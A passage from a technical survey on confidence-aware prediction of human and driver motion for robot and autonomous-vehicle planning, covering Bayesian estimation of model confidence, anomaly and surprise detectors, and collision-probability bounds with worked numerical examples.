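A learned predictor has no Q-values to multiply by β, but it often outputs an uncertainty estimate that a confidence parameter can scale. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the founding work, already describes the method as keeping a belief over one parameter that governs the variance of the human motion model.

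Nakamura and Bansal apply the idea to Trajectron++, a published neural network that forecasts a driver's steering rate and acceleration as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. They replace Σ with Σ/β and leave μ unchanged. At β = 1 the forecast is the same as the network's original, and at β = 0.03 its standard deviation is 5.8 times as large.

Their filter uses only two *anchor* values, β_high = 1 and a smaller β_low, and starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. After every observation it multiplies each belief by the Gaussian density that the anchor gives to the observed action, rescales the two so that they sum to 1, and mixes in a little of the initial belief. The β that widens the forecast is then the average of the two anchors, weighted by the belief:

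$$\beta_t=\beta_{low}\,b^{+}_t(\beta_{low})+\beta_{high}\,b^{+}_t(\beta_{high}).$$

Suppose the network predicts that a driver will hold her speed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, and β_low is 0.03. Before any evidence, β is 0.515, so the forecast is 1.4 times as wide as the network's. She then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, four standard deviations from the prediction. The narrow distribution gives this action a density about 400 times lower than the wide one does. β falls to 0.032, and the planner's standard deviation grows to 2.8 metres per second squared. With one action dimension and this β_low, an action raises confidence if it is within 1.9 of the network's standard deviations of the prediction, and lowers it otherwise.

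Nakamura and Bansal varied the lower anchor and found that confidence fell equally fast at every setting but returned later when the anchor was higher. It returns later because, under the Gaussian formula, the odds in favor of β_high grow by a factor of 1/√β_low for each action dimension when the driver does exactly what the network predicted. The factor is 5.8 for an anchor of 0.03 but only 1.8 for an anchor of 0.3, because a forecast that is only slightly too wide is hard to tell from a good one. If the smoothing step mixes in 10 percent of the initial belief and confidence has fallen to its minimum, it takes two perfectly predicted actions to bring the belief in β_high above one half with an anchor of 0.03, and four with an anchor of 0.3.

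Raising β_low to make the vehicle less cautious therefore narrows the worst-case forecast and makes it last longer. Nakamura and Bansal chose β_low by hand so that the ego vehicle behaved safely, without too much caution, in the two traffic scenes they then reported. Neither those scenes nor the reachable sets that Nakamura and Bansal compute from the widened forecast show how that value would do in other traffic.

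Averaging the anchors makes planning easier, but it also hides some of the remaining doubt about the model and so understates the probability of rare actions as confidence returns. Suppose the belief in β_low has fallen to 10 percent. The average β is then 0.90, and the forecast gives an action more than three of the network's standard deviations from the mean a probability of 0.4 percent. If the planner instead kept both distributions and gave the wide one a weight of 10 percent, that probability would be about 6 percent.

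The upper anchor also depends on the network's Σ being right. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated Gaussian predictor gives planners misleading uncertainty regions, and proposes enforcing calibration during training. If drivers' actions vary twice as widely as the network predicts, the filter with β_low = 0.03 gradually loses confidence even though the mean is correct. Some widening is then justified, but the filter moves toward a forecast 5.8 times as wide when doubling the width would be enough. If Σ is too large, the filter may not react when a driver departs from the forecast.

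### Judging one predictor against another

Some recent methods compare how well different forecasts explain a road user's behavior. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang et al., 2025) starts with a neural network that predicts five possible trajectories for each surrounding vehicle, without considering how the vehicles affect one another. The planner then goes through the vehicles in turn, starting with the ego vehicle, and shifts probability toward trajectories that avoid the others. After ten rounds, it may predict that the driver behind will brake to let the ego vehicle change lanes. This prediction is useful when correct, but acting on it is dangerous if the driver doesn't brake.

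The planner therefore keeps a confidence c for each surrounding vehicle, the probability that the adjusted forecast explains the vehicle's motion better than the network's original forecast. At each step, it compares the vehicle's observed state with the most likely trajectory from each forecast, using Gaussian densities with the same covariance, and updates c by Bayes' rule. For example, if the standard deviation is one metre and the vehicle is one metre from the adjusted forecast and two metres from the original, c rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

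The confidence then enters the weight w of each trajectory,

$$w^{k+1}=w^{k}\,e^{\,c\,R^{k}},$$

where R is the trajectory's reward in round k. A trajectory with a reward of −1.5 loses 78 percent of its weight in one round when c = 1 and 14 percent when c = 0.1. So c multiplies a reward in an exponent, just as β does, but it has a different effect at zero. The Boltzmann model at β = 0 spreads its forecast evenly over all actions, whereas this planner at c = 0 returns to the neural network's forecast, which can be narrow and wrong.

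Comparing two forecasts also doesn't show whether either is accurate. If both are three metres off, the densities are equal and c does not change. The published update also has no smoothing step, so in a long encounter c can settle near 0 or 1 and respond slowly to a change, as the unsmoothed belief over β did.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the effect of the confidence estimate by switching it off in simulations where SMART, the model that Jeon and colleagues also probed, controlled the other vehicles. The estimate improved the time-to-collision score on random scenarios, and improved it more on 30 lane changes. This score measures whether the ego vehicle stayed more than 0.95 seconds away from a collision at current speeds and headings. The other scores, including collisions, showed no consistent trend. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the estimate is crucial for safety, but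 a gain on one warning measure in 30 interactive scenarios supports only a weaker claim. Their planner also scored 11 percent higher on the lane changes than the planner that supplies its candidate trajectories, but that gain reflects the whole method, not just the estimate.

*The Constitutional Filter* (2024) applies a similar idea to tracking. The filter predicts a vehicle's motion partly from the rules the vehicle should be following, learns how much to trust those rules, and reduces their influence when trust is low. The paper reports that faulty rules therefore do not degrade the tracking.

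Other methods estimate a characteristic of the driver. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers widely use Bayesian inference and Kalman filters to estimate people's goals and rationality. A Kalman filter represents its estimate as a Gaussian with a mean and a variance. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) uses one to estimate a single number that describes how a driver responds to the ego vehicle. The number can take any value, so no grid is necessary. But once the linearized model and the noise levels are fixed, the variance shrinks on the same schedule whether the driver's actions match the predictions or contradict them. A planner that uses this variance to measure confidence in the model can therefore assign high confidence to a model that does not describe the driver.

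### Settings and the signs of a bad one

The lowest value on the grid limits how low the estimated confidence can go. If the grid had contained only β = 1 and β = 5, a driver who accelerates at every step would push all the belief to β = 1, and the forecast would still give her next acceleration a probability of only 3.5 percent. A belief that stays at the lowest value for seconds at a time is a sign of this problem. Adding a value at or near zero fixes it and also lets the planner compare the model with random guessing.

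The engineer has to reset the grid of β values whenever the reward changes, because β has meaning only relative to the reward's scale. If the gaps between Q-values grow but the grid doesn't change, small hesitations make the belief collapse to the lowest β. The scale can also change within one encounter. With a reward based on squared distance to the goal, as in Lu and colleagues' example, stepping away from a goal ten metres off scores 40 worse than stepping toward it, but the difference is only 8 when the goal is two metres off. The same mistake therefore lowers confidence more when the goal is farther away.

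The initial belief matters most before anything surprising has happened. One acceleration by the driver expected to yield overturns even an initial belief that puts 98 percent on β = 5, but by then the ego vehicle has planned its approach on the assumption that she will yield. Smoothing also pulls the belief back toward its initial value, so the initial belief keeps influencing the forecast throughout the encounter.

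A forgetting rate that is too low produces the long delays in the worked example, while one that is too high prevents the vehicle from ever becoming confident. With ε = 0.1 and a uniform initial belief over the three values of β, β = 0.1 and β = 1 always keep at least 3.3 percent of the belief each. Together they give a chance of almost 3 percent that the driver accelerates within two seconds, however long she has been braking. If each acceleration led to a collision, a planner that allows a 1 percent risk, as Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter does, would never enter the junction, even when drivers were plainly giving way.

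Bayes' rule in this form also treats each observation as new evidence, which is wrong when measurements come faster than people make decisions. The motion-capture system that Fisac and colleagues used records about 235 positions a second. At that rate, a driver who decides once to brake and holds the pedal for half a second would supply 117 observations. If the Q-values stay the same, each observation favors β = 5 over β = 1 by 1.4 to 1, and together they make the odds more than 10¹⁷ to 1. The usual symptom is a belief that jumps between extremes within a fraction of a second. The software can update only about as often as people make new choices, or raise each observation's probability to a power below 1 so that it counts for less. The forgetting rate has to be adjusted to the update rate, because 10 percent per half second is only 0.09 percent per measurement at 235 a second.

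The engineer also chooses whether to score single actions or whole stretches of path. Scoring single actions gives an immediate answer but misses small deviations that continue in the same direction. In the pedestrian model, a step 20 degrees off course toward a goal ten metres away lowers Q by only 0.07, which makes it about 6 percent less likely than a direct step at β = 1. Confidence then stays fairly high while the person moves steadily away from the forecast. Scoring a whole stretch detects this drift, but the software must wait for the stretch to end. The result also depends on the alternative paths used for comparison, which introduces the near-duplicate problem that Bobu and colleagues describe.

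## Telling unmodeled behavior from ordinary noise

A low estimate of β indicates that the model fits a person badly, but not why. Suppose the planner expects the driver on the side road to yield and has observed six of her actions. If she is careless, she might brake, hold speed and accelerate twice each, in no particular order. If she is in a hurry and means to go first, a goal the planner does not list, she accelerates six times. Without smoothing, the Bayes filter on β puts 97 percent of its probability on β = 0.1 for the careless driver and practically all of it there for the hurried one. The planner therefore forecasts the same 28 percent chance of accelerating at the next step for both, which is about right for the careless driver and far too low for the hurried one.

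A high confidence estimate can also mislead. For the driver who wants a parking space before the junction, confidence in the model rises until she stops in the lane.

### Low confidence under every hypothesis

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a test for a hypothesis space that lacks what the person wants. (This is a different paper from the study of near-duplicate paths.) Their robot learns a person's preferences from the way she moves its arm. It keeps a joint belief over the preferences θ and the confidence β, and it raises a flag when

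$$\arg\max_{\beta}\; b(\beta\mid\theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The robot has a warning of unmodeled behavior when the most probable β is below a threshold ε whichever preferences θ it assumes. It cannot get this warning from a belief over θ alone, because that belief only ranks the hypotheses against each other.

When a person demonstrates a whole movement, the robot scores her path ξ by

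$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi')}},$$

where Φ lists the path's features and θ their weights. The minus sign is there because the features count as costs. Every θ has length 1, which fixes the scale of β. The researchers compared each path with 1,500 computer-generated alternatives and used 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, which makes 171 combinations.

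Twelve people then guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expected the robot's belief to settle on the right weights with a high β if the model included the feature that a person cared about, and to spread over all the weights at low β if it did not.

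When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. The most probable β was 100 for the best single demonstration but about 1 for all 12 pooled, because two people had passed too close to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the belief spread out at the lowest values of β, as predicted.

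Two further cases went against the hypotheses. With a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and these made the robot wrongly confident that people were trying to avoid the laptop. The robot made the opposite mistake when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The optimal path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration seemed to fit poorly even though the robot's model included the relevant feature. Pooling all 12 demonstrations fixed this, but a driver at a junction provides only one, unfinished demonstration.

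The second estimator handles *physical corrections*, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The joint belief is too slow to update here, so the robot estimates β from how efficiently she pushed:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here u is her push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes it down, while someone who wants it upright twists it, changing its height only by accident and with far more force than that change needed. A push 10 percent stronger than necessary gives an estimate 14 times as high as a push twice as strong as necessary.

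The researchers then learned, from pushes whose purpose they knew, which estimates are typical when the robot has the relevant feature and which are typical when it does not. The robot uses this to compute the probability that its model explains a new push, and it changes its weights in proportion to that probability.

In recordings from 12 more people, estimates were higher on average when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017), though the high estimates varied widely. A final study with 12 participants compared the method with one that learns equally from every push. The new method ended closer to the intended behavior when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but the two did not differ significantly when the robot had it. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding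 what they wanted.

### What carries over to traffic

The joint belief, the flag and the logarithmic grid apply directly to a driver with a list of possible intentions, but the correction estimator does not, because it relies on people pushing the robot and road users don't push the ego vehicle. The experiments also differ from driving because the people were trying to communicate with the robot, whereas drivers mostly are not, and because the robot analyzed complete demonstrations offline.

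The flag's timing is also harder to set in traffic. In one example, the joint filter has two hypotheses, "intends to yield" and "intends to go first", and three values of β, 0.1, 1 and 5. The driver holds her speed, perhaps because she has not seen the ego vehicle. If the starting belief is even and ε is anywhere between 0.1 and 1, one observation is enough to raise the flag, although only a little over half of the belief under each hypothesis is on β = 0.1. If the engineer requires 90 percent, raising the flag takes eight observations, or four seconds. A car at 14 metres per second covers 56 metres in that time.

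The flag also cannot separate a driver who acts at random from one pursuing an unlisted goal, because both get a low β under every hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method cannot tell a missing hypothesis from a failure of the Boltzmann model itself. They also point out that a larger hypothesis space makes detection harder, because some hypothesis will usually explain a short stretch of behavior. A planner with 50 possible goals will raise the flag less often than one with two, partly because some goals will fit by coincidence.

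### Accumulating surprise and paying for delay

A simpler alarm does without β and adds up the log-probabilities of the last w actions:

$$L_t=\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}\log P(u_i\mid x_i).$$

The alarm triggers when L falls below a fixed threshold, but an improbable action isn't necessarily odd. If a model correctly assigns equal probability to 96 actions, each has a probability of about 1 percent, and a threshold above that treats all of them as failures.

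Comparing each action with random guessing removes this problem. The *cumulative sum*, a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of measurements, becomes, for the three actions of the yielding driver,

$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\log\frac{1/3}{P(u_t\mid x_t)}\right).$$

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. At β = 1, braking lowers S by 0.75, holding speed raises it by 0.25, and accelerating raises it by 2.25. Because S cannot fall below zero, ten seconds of steady braking cannot make it negative and so delay a later alarm.

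Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. A car at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 14²/(2 × 4) = 24.5 metres to stop, and it travels another 7 metres for every half second before braking starts. The table gives the average time between false alarms for a driver who follows the yielding model at β = 1. For a driver who accelerates at every step, it gives the detection delay and the distance the ego vehicle travels from her first acceleration until it stops.

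| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay when she accelerates | Distance covered before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 80 seconds | 1.0 s | 38.5 m |
| 5 | about 8 minutes | 1.5 s | 45.5 m |

If ten such drivers are in view, the lower threshold gives a false alarm every eight seconds and the higher one every 50 seconds, which is too often if each alarm triggers hard braking. It helps to use a low threshold for a mild response and a high one for a strong response. Slowing from 14 to 12 metres per second shortens the braking distance by 6.5 metres, which makes up for almost half a second of delay. Smaller departures take much longer to detect. A driver who holds her speed triggers the alarm after six seconds at h = 3 and ten seconds at h = 5, by which time she has probably crossed the junction.

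The direction of the errors can separate carelessness from purpose. If a forecast gives a mean and a standard deviation, the software can add up each action's signed distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Independent errors largely cancel, so after n observations their sum is typically about √n, while the sum from a constant bias grows in proportion to n. If a driver always accelerates half a standard deviation harder than predicted, her sum after 16 observations averages 8, compared with typical noise of 4. The filter that Nakamura and Bansal apply to a neural network would instead raise its confidence in the forecast. But 16 observations take eight seconds, and real errors are often correlated, which makes false alarms more common than this calculation implies.

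### Surprise measures for learned predictors

Researchers at Waymo, which operates automated vehicles, have adapted measures of surprise from neuroscience to neural networks that predict positions. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, start from *surprisal*, −log P(x), where P is an earlier forecast of where a road user would be now and x is where she is. For continuous positions, surprisal depends on how finely the software divides the road, and it is above zero even when the most likely outcome occurs. Their first new measure, *Residual Information*, avoids both problems by comparing the outcome with the most likely one:

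$$h_r(x;P)=\log\frac{\max_{x'}P(x')}{P(x)}.$$

For a Gaussian forecast, the measure is 2 at a position two standard deviations from the mean. For the Boltzmann model, it is β times the difference in Q-value between the best action and the one the driver took. In the yielding scene at β = 1, its values are 0, 1 and 3.

Their second measure, *Antithesis*, compares two forecasts for the same future moment. P is the forecast made a couple of seconds ago, and P(x | y) is the one made now, after new observations y. The usual comparison, called Bayesian surprise, is the KL divergence between them. Antithesis computes the same integral, but only over a set C of outcomes that the old forecast considered less likely than average and that have since become more likely:

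$$A=\int_{C}P(x\mid y)\,\log\frac{P(x\mid y)}{P(x)}\,dx.$$

Suppose a driver has her turn signal on, and the old forecast gives a 50 percent chance that she keeps her lane, 48 percent that she changes lanes and 2 percent that she brakes hard. If the new forecast puts 98 percent on the lane change and 1 percent on each alternative, Bayesian surprise is 0.65 but Antithesis is zero, because the old forecast already considered a lane change likely. If the new forecast instead puts 90 percent on hard braking and 5 percent on each of the others, Antithesis is 3.4. The forecast can also change before the car is far from its predicted position, as when it has just started to brake hard.

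Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on only two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Between peaks, antithesis stayed at zero more often than Bayesian surprise did. Comparing with an older forecast made its peaks higher and earlier, but changing how far ahead the forecasts looked had no consistent effect. They add that a practical alarm must also filter for relevance, because an unexpected stop on a parallel road is surprising but does not matter to the ego vehicle.

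*Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, a student project at Chalmers University of Technology, evaluated three surprise measures alongside time headway, the number of seconds between one car and the next, on cut-ins from a highway traffic dataset. In identifying cut-ins that had been hand-labeled as risky, headway had an average precision of 0.982, Antithesis 0.949, Bayesian surprise 0.912 and Residual Information 0.781. This test favors headway, because how risky a cut-in looks depends largely on the size of the gap. Surprise may be more useful where danger builds up before two vehicles are close.

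Later work in this area mostly selects or evaluates recorded scenes. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, alter one vehicle's trajectory and measure how far the predicted futures of the others shift. The best version of their measure correlates above 0.82 with a model of human judgments about which scenes are interactive. A scene can score highly even when the predictor is entirely correct, so a high score doesn't show that the predictions are wrong. Waymo (2026) describes ReD, an automated model of how a human handles a conflict, as a tool for evaluating large sets of test scenarios.

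All the alarms so far wait for a person to do something unexpected. *Out-of-distribution scores* can warn earlier, because they measure how far a scene is from the predictor's training data. One version trains K copies of the network and measures how much their predictions μₖ disagree:

$$d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_k-\bar\mu\rVert^2,$$

where μ̄ is their average. Another estimates how densely the training examples surround the current scene. Either could raise an alarm for a carnival float before it moves. Neither is likely to do so for an ordinary car at an ordinary junction whose driver is about to ignore a stop sign, because nothing in the scene is unusual until she fails to brake.

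### Alarms only for errors that matter

If the planner expects a car in the next lane to go straight and it turns away from the ego vehicle, the error is harmless. If it turns into the ego vehicle's lane, an error of the same size is dangerous. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) separates the two cases with the planner's cost function, which is higher when a situation is worse for the ego vehicle. The software draws M possible futures from the forecast and computes the cost of each. When the predicted moment arrives, it computes the cost of what actually happened and raises an alarm if that is at least as high as the (M − n)-th lowest of the forecast costs.

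The method comes with a guarantee. If an anomaly means that the actual cost is in the top fraction p of the forecast's costs, the false-positive rate is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{M-i}.$$

The limit on the false-negative rate is 1 minus this sum, so the guarantee can set a low limit on one rate or the other but not both. With p = 5 percent, limiting false positives to 5 percent requires 59 samples and an alarm only when the actual cost reaches the highest sampled cost. Limiting false negatives to 5 percent with the same samples requires an alarm whenever the actual cost reaches the 53rd lowest sampled cost.

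Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 260 simulated scenarios, with 2,568 hand-labeled forecasts. The table gives each detector's area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) and its error rates at its best threshold. The cost-shift tests, which look for a change in the distribution of costs, most resemble a cumulative sum.

| Detector | Area under curve | False positives | False negatives |
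|---|---|---|---|
| Cost quantile (their method) | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Cost-shift test, partial | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Cost-shift test, uniform | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Worst-case reachability | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood threshold | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

On separate recordings of human driving without any unsafe situations, the likelihood threshold raised an alarm 58.5 percent of the time and the cost-quantile detector about 6 percent. Checking whether an error matters clearly reduces false alarms, but only 3.5 percent of the labeled forecasts contained a dangerous error, so at the rates in the table about seven in ten of the best detector's alarms are still false. The version designed to miss at most 5 percent of anomalies missed 13.9 percent of the hand-labeled ones, because the errors people considered dangerous did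 not match the top 5 percent of costs. The detector also compares the actual cost with costs that the predictor itself forecast, and it can raise an alarm only after the situation has become worse.

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, measure instead how much better the ego vehicle could have done. Their starting point is *regret*, the reward of the best plan in hindsight, given what the other drivers actually did, minus the reward of the plan that the vehicle carried out. A gap of the same size can mean different things in different scenes, so they replace rewards with probabilities:

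$$\text{Reg}_t=\max_{a}P(a\mid \hat a^{H})-P(\hat a\mid \hat a^{H}).$$

Here â is the ego vehicle's actual plan, âᴴ is the other drivers' actual behavior, and P is the probability that the planner would choose a plan if it knew that behavior. In one pair of scenes, ordinary regret was 11.4 for a collision during a lane change and 11.7 for a sharp swerve. The probability version ranked the collision as worse, with 0.56 against 0.34 for the swerve.

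They applied the measure to 96 simulated driving scenes of 20 seconds each. The 20 or so scenes with the highest regret overlapped by only 35 percent with those that had the largest errors in predicted position. Some of the largest position errors were for distant vehicles. The cost-quantile detector flagged every scene, probably because the predictor had learned from real traffic and the simulated drivers behaved differently. Calculating regret requires knowing what the other road users did, so a plan's regret can be calculated only after the moment to act has passed. Regret is therefore suited to finding failures in recorded drives, and warnings during a drive have to come from a faster method.

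### What can follow an alarm

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot's model does not account for a person's input, the robot can stop and ask her, or ignore the input and carry on. A vehicle in traffic rarely has time to ask, and ignoring a driver because the model does not account for her behavior would be dangerous.

Widening the forecast is the safest first step because the planner can do it as soon as confidence falls, without diagnosing the cause, and undo it if the alarm was false. However, the vehicle then slows or waits for as long as the forecast stays wide, even if the driver's goal has become obvious.

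Adding a goal avoids that drawback when the new goal is right. Signed errors that stay in the same direction suggest an unmodeled goal, and a map may supply candidates, such as a driveway or a parking space. Suppose the new goal starts with 1 percent of the belief and gives each observed action a probability of 0.9, while the other 99 percent is on a hypothesis that predicts no better than random guessing among three actions. The new goal then needs five observations, or 2.5 seconds, to pass 50 percent. If it starts at 10 percent, it needs three. Fisac and colleagues warn that refitting a model to the little data available during an encounter risks overfitting. Inventing a goal to explain three or four actions is a clear example. A missing feature, such as the opening door of a parked car, is harder to add because the software has to recognize the feature and recompute every Q-value that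 depends on it.

The planner can also switch to another predictor, such as one that assumes each vehicle keeps its current speed and heading. It should first check that the substitute explains the last few actions better than random guessing does, since an alarm about one model doesn't show that another is accurate. Switching also changes the forecast abruptly, and if the alarm score hovers around its threshold, the vehicle may brake and accelerate repeatedly. The planner can prevent this by using a lower threshold for returning to the original predictor than for leaving it.

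After the drive, engineers can use the failures to retrain the predictor. When Nakamura and colleagues retrained on the 20 of 76 simulated scenes with the highest regret, the total collision cost fell from 10.8 to 3.8 on a difficult test set of only three scenes. Retraining on 20 random scenes reduced it to 7.2, and retraining on all 76 reduced it to 1.2.

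## Spreading the prediction and limiting collision probability

When confidence in the model falls, the planner needs a forecast that reflects this uncertainty and a rule for choosing among paths that all carry some risk. Fisac and colleagues use the belief over β to compute the probability that the person will be at each location at each future moment. The planner then rejects any path on which the probability of collision is too high.

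### From a belief to a map of positions

The software first averages the action probabilities over β, weighting each value of β by the belief in it. In the yielding scene, the driver's chance of accelerating is 0.28 at β = 0.1, 0.035 at β = 1 and practically zero at β = 5. Before any observation, the three values are equally likely, so the average is 0.11. After she has braked, held her speed and accelerated, the beliefs in the three values are 0.85, 0.15 and almost zero, and the average is 0.24.

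The software then carries the averaged probabilities forward through the dynamics step by step, as in any Boltzmann forecast:

$$P(x_{\tau+1})=\sum_{x_\tau}P(x_\tau)\sum_{u}P(x_{\tau+1}\mid x_\tau,u)\sum_{\beta}b(\beta)\,P(u\mid x_\tau;\beta,\theta).$$

Suppose she approaches the junction at 4 metres per second, and braking or accelerating changes her speed by 1 metre per second in each half-second step. After the three observed actions she is again moving at 4 metres per second, so the forecasts before and after them start from the same speed. The table gives the probability of each distance she might cover in the next second.

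| Distance covered | 2.5 m | 3 m | 3.5 m | 4 m | 4.5 m | 5 m | 5.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| After brake, hold, accelerate | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The chance that she covers at least 4.5 metres has risen from 13 to 32 percent. The map has to record speed as well as position, because she can reach the same position at different speeds. She travels 3.5 metres if she brakes and then accelerates, or if she holds her speed and then brakes, but she ends the first sequence at 4 metres per second and the second at 3.

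The formula averages over β afresh at every step, as if the model's fit could change completely each half second. It is more sensible to keep one β for a whole path, forecast separately for each value, and average the finished forecasts, because a model that fits a driver badly now will probably still fit her badly half a second later. Four accelerations in a row would put her in the ego vehicle's path. Under the even starting belief, the chance of this is about 1 in 8,200 when averaging at every step and 1 in 490 when keeping one β for the whole path. Lu and colleagues average at every step in their equations, but in their algorithm each simulated copy of a person keeps its β and its goal for the whole forecast.

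Lowering β also widens the forecast only to a limited extent, because at β = 0 a pedestrian in Fisac and colleagues' model picks a new random direction at every step, and most of her movements cancel out. If she always walks at one metre per second, her typical (root-mean-square) distance from the starting point after three seconds is 1.7 metres with one-second steps, 1.2 metres with half-second steps and 0.55 metres with steps of a tenth of a second. A real person who walks steadily at that speed toward a goal the model doesn't list is three metres away by then, so the β = 0 forecast places her too close to where she started.

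Shorter steps also shrink the differences in Q. Ten metres from the goal, Q is 2 higher for a one-metre step forward than for a one-metre step backward, but only 0.2 higher when the steps are ten centimetres. At β = 5, the odds of forward against backward fall from about 22,000 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. An engineer who shortens the time step has to rescale β and should let each random choice last about as long as a real change of direction.

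### Checking a path against the map

The robot does not follow its planned path exactly. Fisac and colleagues plan paths as if their quadcopter were a point that can move at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, but the real one has to tilt before it can accelerate, and air currents push it around. They account for this with FaSTrack, an existing method that computes in advance how far the robot can stray from any plan.

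*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) describes the calculation as a game of pursuit. The planned point moves to escape the robot, and wind up to some maximum strength pushes to widen the gap between them, while the robot steers as well as possible to keep it small. The largest possible gap is the *tracking error bound*. Solving the game also gives the steering rule that keeps the robot within the bound, which the robot stores as a look-up table. For the quadcopter, the bound is a box around the planned position.

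The planner then finds which positions of the person could mean a collision with any point in that box. Fisac and colleagues forbid the quadcopter to enter a square 0.3 metres wide around the person, at any height. If the box were 0.2 metres wide, the positions where the person could be hit would fill a square 0.5 metres wide around the planned position. The planner adds up the forecast probability inside this square and, if the total exceeds 1 percent, discards the planned position along with every longer path through it, which saves a lot of search.

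The total is calculated for the worst tracking error, so it is an upper limit on the collision risk at that moment if the forecast is right. The risk over a whole path is harder to compute.

### The risk of a whole path

A path is safe only if the robot avoids the person at every moment, and these events depend on one another. Computing the exact risk requires the probability of every route the person could take, which Fisac and colleagues considered too slow for real-time planning. They use the largest single-step risk instead. If p is the risk at each step, the true risk of the path lies between two simple limits:

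$$\max_{\tau}\,p_\tau\;\le\;P_{\text{path}}\;\le\;\sum_{\tau}p_\tau.$$

The planner uses the lower estimate, which is the highest collision probability at any single step. It is accurate when the danger at every step comes from the same possibility, such as a person who may stop in a doorway that the robot passes slowly. It is too low when each step brings a new danger. For example, the robot may cross 20 groups of a pedestrian's possible routes, one after another. If she has a 0.9 percent probability of taking a route in each group, every step stays under the 1 percent limit, but the risk of the whole path is 18 percent.

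Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023) point out in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* that if the steps are treated as independent, the estimated collision probability approaches certainty as the steps get finer. With a risk of 0.9 percent per step, the same two-second path has an estimated total risk of 3.6 percent if the software checks it every half second and 84 percent if it checks 100 times a second. They argue that the right formula depends on the obstacle. Assuming independence suits falling debris or a stream of people. For a fixed pillar whose position is uncertain, the risk is the probability that it lies anywhere in the area the robot sweeps. A single pedestrian is somewhere between these cases.

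Each simulated copy of a person follows one complete route, so the software could estimate the collision risk over the robot's whole path by finding the fraction of copies that meet the robot at any point. With the 8,192 copies that Lu and colleagues use, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points if the true risk were 1 percent. Lu and colleagues instead place the copies on a separate grid at each time step, and the grids don't record which copy is which.

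Fisac and colleagues concede that their approximation is optimistic, but reply that the robot replans constantly and can change course as the estimated risk rises. This is a fair reply for a robot that can stop at once. A car at 14 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 3.5 seconds to stop, so replanning can reduce a danger in the next three seconds but may not remove it. Replanning also helps only if the new forecast is better than the old one. The 2018 paper claims that the robot's paths will be collision-free with arbitrarily high probability, while Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in the 2020 journal version, claim this only "to a good approximation".

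Even an approximation of the single-step risk can be far off. In one case in *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023), numerical integration gave a collision probability of 14.82 percent, while an earlier approximation gave 0.61 percent, low enough to pass a 1 percent limit. Loose upper bounds overestimate the risk, and in the same study they lengthened the robot's path or ruled out every plan. The software in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* relies less on such estimates. It first runs a worst-case check on a pair of vehicles and estimates a collision probability for each future time step only if that check cannot show that the pair is safe.

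### What the quadcopter experiment measured

Fisac and colleagues tested the whole system, filter and planner together, on the 48 recorded walks described earlier. For each walk, they measured the smallest horizontal distance between the simulated quadcopter and the person, and how much sooner or later the quadcopter reached its goal with the inferred β than with each of the two fixed values.

The results are shown as box plots, with medians, quartiles and confidence intervals, and described in words. With 16 walks per setting, the plots are better for ranking the methods than for estimating how much safety the filter adds.

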